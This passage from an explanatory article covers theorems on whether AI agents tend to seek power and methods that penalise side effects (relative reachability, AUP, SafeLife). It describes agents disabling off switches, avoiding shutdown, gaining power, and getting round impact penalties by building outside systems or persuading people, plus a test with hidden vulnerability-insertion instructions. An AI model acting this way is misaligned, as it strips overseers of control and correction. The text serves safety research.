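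Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuted goals need not be goals the agent could easily have had. For example, a patient agent shuts down if its reward function gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states on the left, 1 to each of two states on the right and 0 elsewhere. About four-fifths of the function's permutations make some other action at least as good, but the agent doesn't maximize permutations of its goal. Thorstad compares this with a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes turns the helper into a robber, but that doesn't show the helper could easily have been one. Adding more possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making the person more likely to commit one.

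Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that their method counts all permutations equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that AI designers try to specify good reward functions. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how difficult alignment is, which the theorems don't address.

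### A partial defence

Tarsney defends a more general version of the thesis. In the model, an agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible final outcomes, so the argument doesn't depend on discounting or on rewards at each step. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to total indifference between outcomes.

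A position in the tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). Tarsney defines four ways one position can be more powerful than another, and proves how strongly a random agent tends to choose the more powerful one.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the weaker position, plus others | More likely than not |
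| Interiority | All the lotteries of the weaker position, plus room to shift each of them in every direction | Certain |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, plus others | At least as likely as not |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, plus room to shift each lottery in every direction | More likely than not |

Permuted inclusion resembles Turner and colleagues' copy condition, and it gives the weakest result. In Tarsney's example of why, one action gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the second action offers more power in this sense. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first action, and every agent with the opposite preference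 takes the second. Each action is therefore equally likely to be better, and the extra lottery doesn't change which one is.

These results cover more of the traditional list than the orbit theorems do. A surviving agent can usually get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing, so survival expands its choices. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power can improve the agent's chances whatever its goal, though Tarsney considers this case more tenuous. The results don't cover goal preservation, because Tarsney assumes agents are certain their utilities won't change.

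Tarsney also answers Gallow's worry about triviality. The proofs are fairly elementary, but they have consequences for behaviour. For example, when one position is more powerful than another in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

### Why no single score can be convergent

Most real choices involve trade-offs that none of the four relations can rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could represent a convergent instrumental goal under such weak assumptions about the agent's utilities. Suppose, for example, that there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

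An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Most agents choose the veto if most are of the first type, and the boost if most are of the second, so one can't say which choice is more likely without knowing something about their goals.

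This is a problem for both measures, because each produces a complete ranking by giving every position a number. Empowerment is 0.42 bits with the veto and 0.21 bits with the boost, so it ranks the veto higher, even for a population of agents that would nearly all choose the boost. POWER with equally likely indicator rewards ranks the boost higher, which is wrong for agents that are easy to please. A better distribution over goals can fix POWER's ranking for a particular population, but choosing one requires information about what those agents want.

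The incompleteness matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than absolute power for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable things. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

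### From optimal to trained agents

The orbit theorems assume that agents act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace this assumption with retargetability. Roughly, a decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The pairing argument then applies to parameter settings, since a setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has rearranged versions that lead to the larger set. According to Turner's dissertation, the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking has a lower bound that rises with the amount of power at stake, which is a stronger result than the "at least as many" of the original theorems. But developers don't choose settings at random, so Thorstad's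 objection about permuted goals still applies.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work Thorstad lists among the extensions, consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They show that, under simplifying conditions, an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Excluding goals that conflict with the agent's training partly answers the objection, but the result still requires an assumption about which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

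Turner later became much more critical of the original approach, and in May 2023 added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. It treats reward as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that changes the system's behaviour, and the system need not end up pursuing it. Turner added that the work on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically.

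### One agent's gain and another's loss

All these theorems concern a single agent, so they don't show that its power comes at anyone else's expense. Tarsney gives an example of power that comes at no one's expense. If everyone at a table would go along with any pizza topping that someone suggested, each person has absolute power over the order.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied the question in a simulated maze with 31 open cells. One agent represents a human and learns the best policy for each of its possible goals as if it were alone. The other represents an AI that learns much faster, so it finds the best response to each of the human's fixed policies. The two agents' goals are statistically independent. The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 combinations of positions.

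Positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. The correlation was −0.54 when both agents were short-sighted (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 when both were far-sighted (γ = 0.99). When the agents could not occupy the same cell, the correlation was about −0.45 in both cases. The conflict eased for short-sighted agents because both lost POWER by standing next to each other. It worsened for far-sighted agents because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the AI's POWER was highest where it could do this.

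These experiments show that conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but the setup encourages it. Each agent's reward depends on the combination of both agents' positions, and the human never adapts to the AI's presence.

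## How penalties on side effects use the same quantities

Designers who give an agent a goal usually leave out most of what it should avoid doing. If an agent's only goal is to carry a box across a room quickly, and a vase is in the way, the best policy is to break the vase. Designers can't list every such side effect in advance, and correcting the goal afterwards may be too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine.

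Starting in 2018, two groups of researchers proposed penalizing an agent for changing what it is able to do. These penalties use the same optimal values as POWER. If a robot breaks a machine, it can no longer make any of the machine's products, so its optimal values for many goals fall. An agent that avoids such losses will probably remain able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, even though nobody has told it what that goal is.

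### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum runs over all policies. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y, falls as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if there is no way to get there. With γ = 1, it is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

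Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

penalty(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability. States that have become easier to reach count as 0. Earlier methods penalized an agent only for being unable to return to its starting state, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than the penalty for breaking one. The relative reachability penalty grows with the number of states the agent puts out of reach.

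Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of N auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure the agent's abilities. Let Q_i(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for the i-th auxiliary reward function. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty in attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is

penalty(s, a) = (1/N) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

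"Attainable utility" is another name for optimal value. The original version divides the sum by the total value of doing nothing instead of by N, which keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different environments.

In both methods, designers multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract the result from the task reward. They don't forbid side effects outright, because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

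### The link to POWER

Krakovna and colleagues point out that both penalties have the form

Σ_i w_i · f(V_i(b) − V_i(s)),

where V_i is the optimal value for goal i and w_i is that goal's weight. For relative reachability, the goals are to reach each of the states, and f(d) = max(d, 0) counts only losses. For AUP, the goals are the auxiliary reward functions, and f(d) = |d| counts losses and gains alike. (In AUP, s and b are the states that follow from acting and from doing nothing, and the match is exact up to a constant factor.)

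Reachability fits this form because it is an optimal value under an indicator reward. In the deterministic case from the first section, the optimal value is the reachability, γ^d, divided by 1 − γ. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power also adds up chances of attaining goals, and they call it a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

Let L be the average loss of value across goals and G the average gain. With equal weights, relative reachability is L and AUP is L + G. If f left the differences unchanged, gains would offset losses and the result would be L − G, the fall in average optimal value. POWER is average optimal value with the present reward removed and the rest rescaled. If every state has the same average reward, the fall in POWER is therefore (L − G)(1 − γ)/γ.

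Suppose there are five outcomes in which an agent could settle permanently, and it can initially reach any of four of them with a single action. Each outcome is equally likely to be its goal, and the agent scores 1 if it can attain its goal and 0 if it can't. The table shows the agent's POWER and empowerment after various changes to its options, along with the two penalties for each change.

| Change | POWER | Empowerment | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty |
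|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Swap one outcome for the fifth | 4/5 | 2 bits | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Gain the fifth outcome | 1 | 2.32 bits | 0 | 1/5 |
| Lose one outcome | 3/5 | 1.58 bits | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Only AUP discourages the agent from gaining power. Both methods penalize the swap even though it leaves POWER unchanged, so neither is a penalty on POWER itself. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment for the same reason, since an agent's empowerment might not change if it destroyed a vase and saved a dish of sushi that someone was about to eat. Amodei and colleagues had earlier considered the opposite idea, an agent that minimizes its empowerment, reasoning that more control tends to bring larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

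Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because designers must be able to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch loses no abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. A penalty on gains does, because staying switched on lets the agent better achieve almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also hinder changes that people want.

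The aim of keeping options open doesn't justify penalizing gains. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model a designer who has a probability p of revealing the true reward function at each step. Until then, the agent knows only the distribution from which that function is drawn. They prove that the agent does best by maximizing the average reward plus p/(1 − p) times the change in average optimal value relative to a baseline. Gains offset losses in this formula, so the agent has a reason to increase its POWER. The model assumes that the designer's correction always reaches the agent, and they warn that a real agent with more POWER might prevent it.

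### What to compare the agent with

The choice of baseline also creates incentives. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state with the dish intact, so it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

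The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the agent may have a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase from the belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a penalty that counts gains applies as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

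AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The penalty then counts each action only once, and the agent no longer gains by offsetting its earlier effects. However, comparing only the next step would miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Both groups therefore simulate a period of inaction after each alternative and compare the results.

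*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this isn't always enough. In its example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner added that AUP would even penalize closing the door, because saving the vase changes the agent's abilities relative to that default.

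Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. They rely on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. For example, designers could reward the agent for every step the vase is intact instead of once for picking it up. Any inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is reasonably safe. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

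### The future-tasks method

The same 2020 paper derives a reward for keeping options open from a simple assumption: after its current task, the agent will get a second, randomly chosen task in the same environment. Each possible second task is to reach a particular state. In addition to its ordinary reward, the agent gets a bonus proportional to

(1/|S|) · Σ_y reach(s, y).

This is an average optimal value over indicator goals, so it is closely related to POWER under indicator rewards. An agent that maximizes it will interfere, for instance by taking the sushi off the belt because some future tasks require the sushi.

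To prevent this, the researchers introduce an imaginary second agent that starts from the inaction baseline b. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. In a deterministic environment, this replaces reach(s, y) with the smaller of reach(s, y) and reach(b, y). For each state y,

max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0) = reach(b, y) − min(reach(s, y), reach(b, y)).

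The left side is that state's contribution to relative reachability, and the last term is its contribution to the new bonus. They differ only in sign and by reach(b, y), which the agent can't influence, so the two methods create the same incentives. The paper also proves that in a deterministic environment no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy, which rules out interference.

The proof doesn't cover environments with chance events. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it also shouldn't break the vase on the occasions when the visitor would have left it alone. The right comparison is with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which is hard to know outside a simulation.

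### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five. Each one tested for a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

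In four of the environments, the agent could complete its task without the side effect. In the off-switch environment, it could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the task unfinished.

For AUP, the researchers used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They then changed one design choice at a time.

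| Agent | Baseline | What the penalty counts | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Crate, person, off switch |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses and gains | None |
| AUP variant | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Off switch |
| AUP variant | Inaction from the start | Losses and gains | Vase |
| AUP variant | Starting state | Losses and gains | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Losses only | Off switch, vase |

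AUP's advantage over relative reachability apparently came from its baseline and its penalty on gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes. AUP itself passed all five only when the agent could simulate the delayed effects of its actions. A version that couldn't do this failed the off-switch test.

In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues varied the same design choices for two penalties, one based on reachability and the other on auxiliary reward functions. The two penalties mostly gave the same results. With the starting state as the baseline, both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents under either penalty disabled the off switch when only losses were penalized, but left it alone when gains were penalized too.

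However, the researchers chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true goal, which the agent never saw. The results show that a suitable weight existed, but not that a designer who couldn't specify the true goal would have found it.

The future-tasks paper tested its method in similar environments. The real agent interfered with the sushi in every episode when the method left out the imaginary second agent, and in no episodes when the method included it. In a box-pushing puzzle with two boxes, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state left both boxes stuck, while the future-tasks agent left neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with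 no penalty.

### Scaling up to SafeLife

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is impractical in large environments. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, judged that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. They built a test for such methods from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, so disturbing them counts as a side effect.

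In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward function. They trained a neural network to compress images of the game, gathered by an agent moving at random, into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The reward therefore contained no information about green cells being important.

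On the task with randomly appearing yellow cells, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an otherwise similar agent with no penalty, and earned 11% more reward. On the other three tasks, it caused 28%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent, and it earned less reward on the task with the 63% figure. A simple penalty on any difference from the starting state protected green cells better than AUP on two of the tasks where little changed by itself, but with that penalty the agent usually earned no reward when yellow cells kept appearing.

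Surprisingly, one arbitrary reward function was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal values for different goals rise and fall together, so destroying things lowers most of them. But they couldn't explain why using four or eight auxiliary reward functions gave worse results than using one. The earlier gridworld experiments were similarly puzzling, because as few as five random reward functions had been enough to protect the crate. Turner told AXRP that trying to understand why AUP worked led to the research on POWER.

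### Abilities outside the agent

Both penalties measure what the agent itself can do, so they can miss abilities it gives to another system. The agent could build a system that pursues the agent's goal with abilities the agent lacks. In the five-outcome example, the new system might be able to reach all five outcomes while the agent can still reach only its original four, giving an AUP penalty of 0.

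In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) set out the conditions for such a loophole. The new system must be outside the agent's control, because otherwise its abilities would count as the agent's own, and building it must not trigger the penalty. They consider these conditions easy to meet, and note that an agent might get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

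The loophole undermines limits on gaining abilities but does not directly affect limits on losing them, because the agent's own losses still count. Naiff and Goel argue that relative reachability is vulnerable in another way, because a powerful enough agent could make drastic changes with little penalty as long as it remained able to reverse them.

The agent's abilities are also only a stand-in for people's abilities. On AXRP, Turner explained that people's possible actions are much harder to specify than a robot's. If people can still redirect the robot, and it can still do what they want, their losses are limited. That reasoning depends on people staying in control, which an agent that gains power could prevent. Turner acknowledges in his dissertation that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

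### Setting the weight

An agent does nothing if the weight on the penalty is too large and can cause harm if it is too small. A cautious designer could start with a large weight and lower it until the agent completes its task. Naiff and Goel point out that this works only if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe, and the designer can recognise harm that may appear much later.

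*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three limitations of AUP. It requires optimal values for every auxiliary reward function, provides no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. The paper's alternative keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaces the optimal values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty therefore need not measure the agent's abilities, and it is connected to POWER only if the scores happen to be optimal values.

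The method adjusts the weight λ after each action:

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size. Harm therefore makes the agent more cautious, and a run of harmless actions makes it less so. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, provided that the default action is harmless and every other action gets a different score from it from at least one overseer.

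In a test of the method on 300 software problems, an AI agent proposed three solutions to each. About half the time, the most thorough solution came with a secret instruction to insert a security vulnerability. Always choosing the most thorough solution let through a vulnerability in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 10%, the new method let through 9.7% and solved 15.3%, compared with 12% solved by always choosing the cautious default.

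They also compared the adjustable weight with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons. When both methods caused harm on about 23% of steps, the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one.

The guarantee depends on someone observing the harm, although the paper shows that it weakens only gradually if reports are noisy or late. It also applies to an average over many actions, so the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. This limitation matters for off switches because an agent may need to disable its off switch only once.
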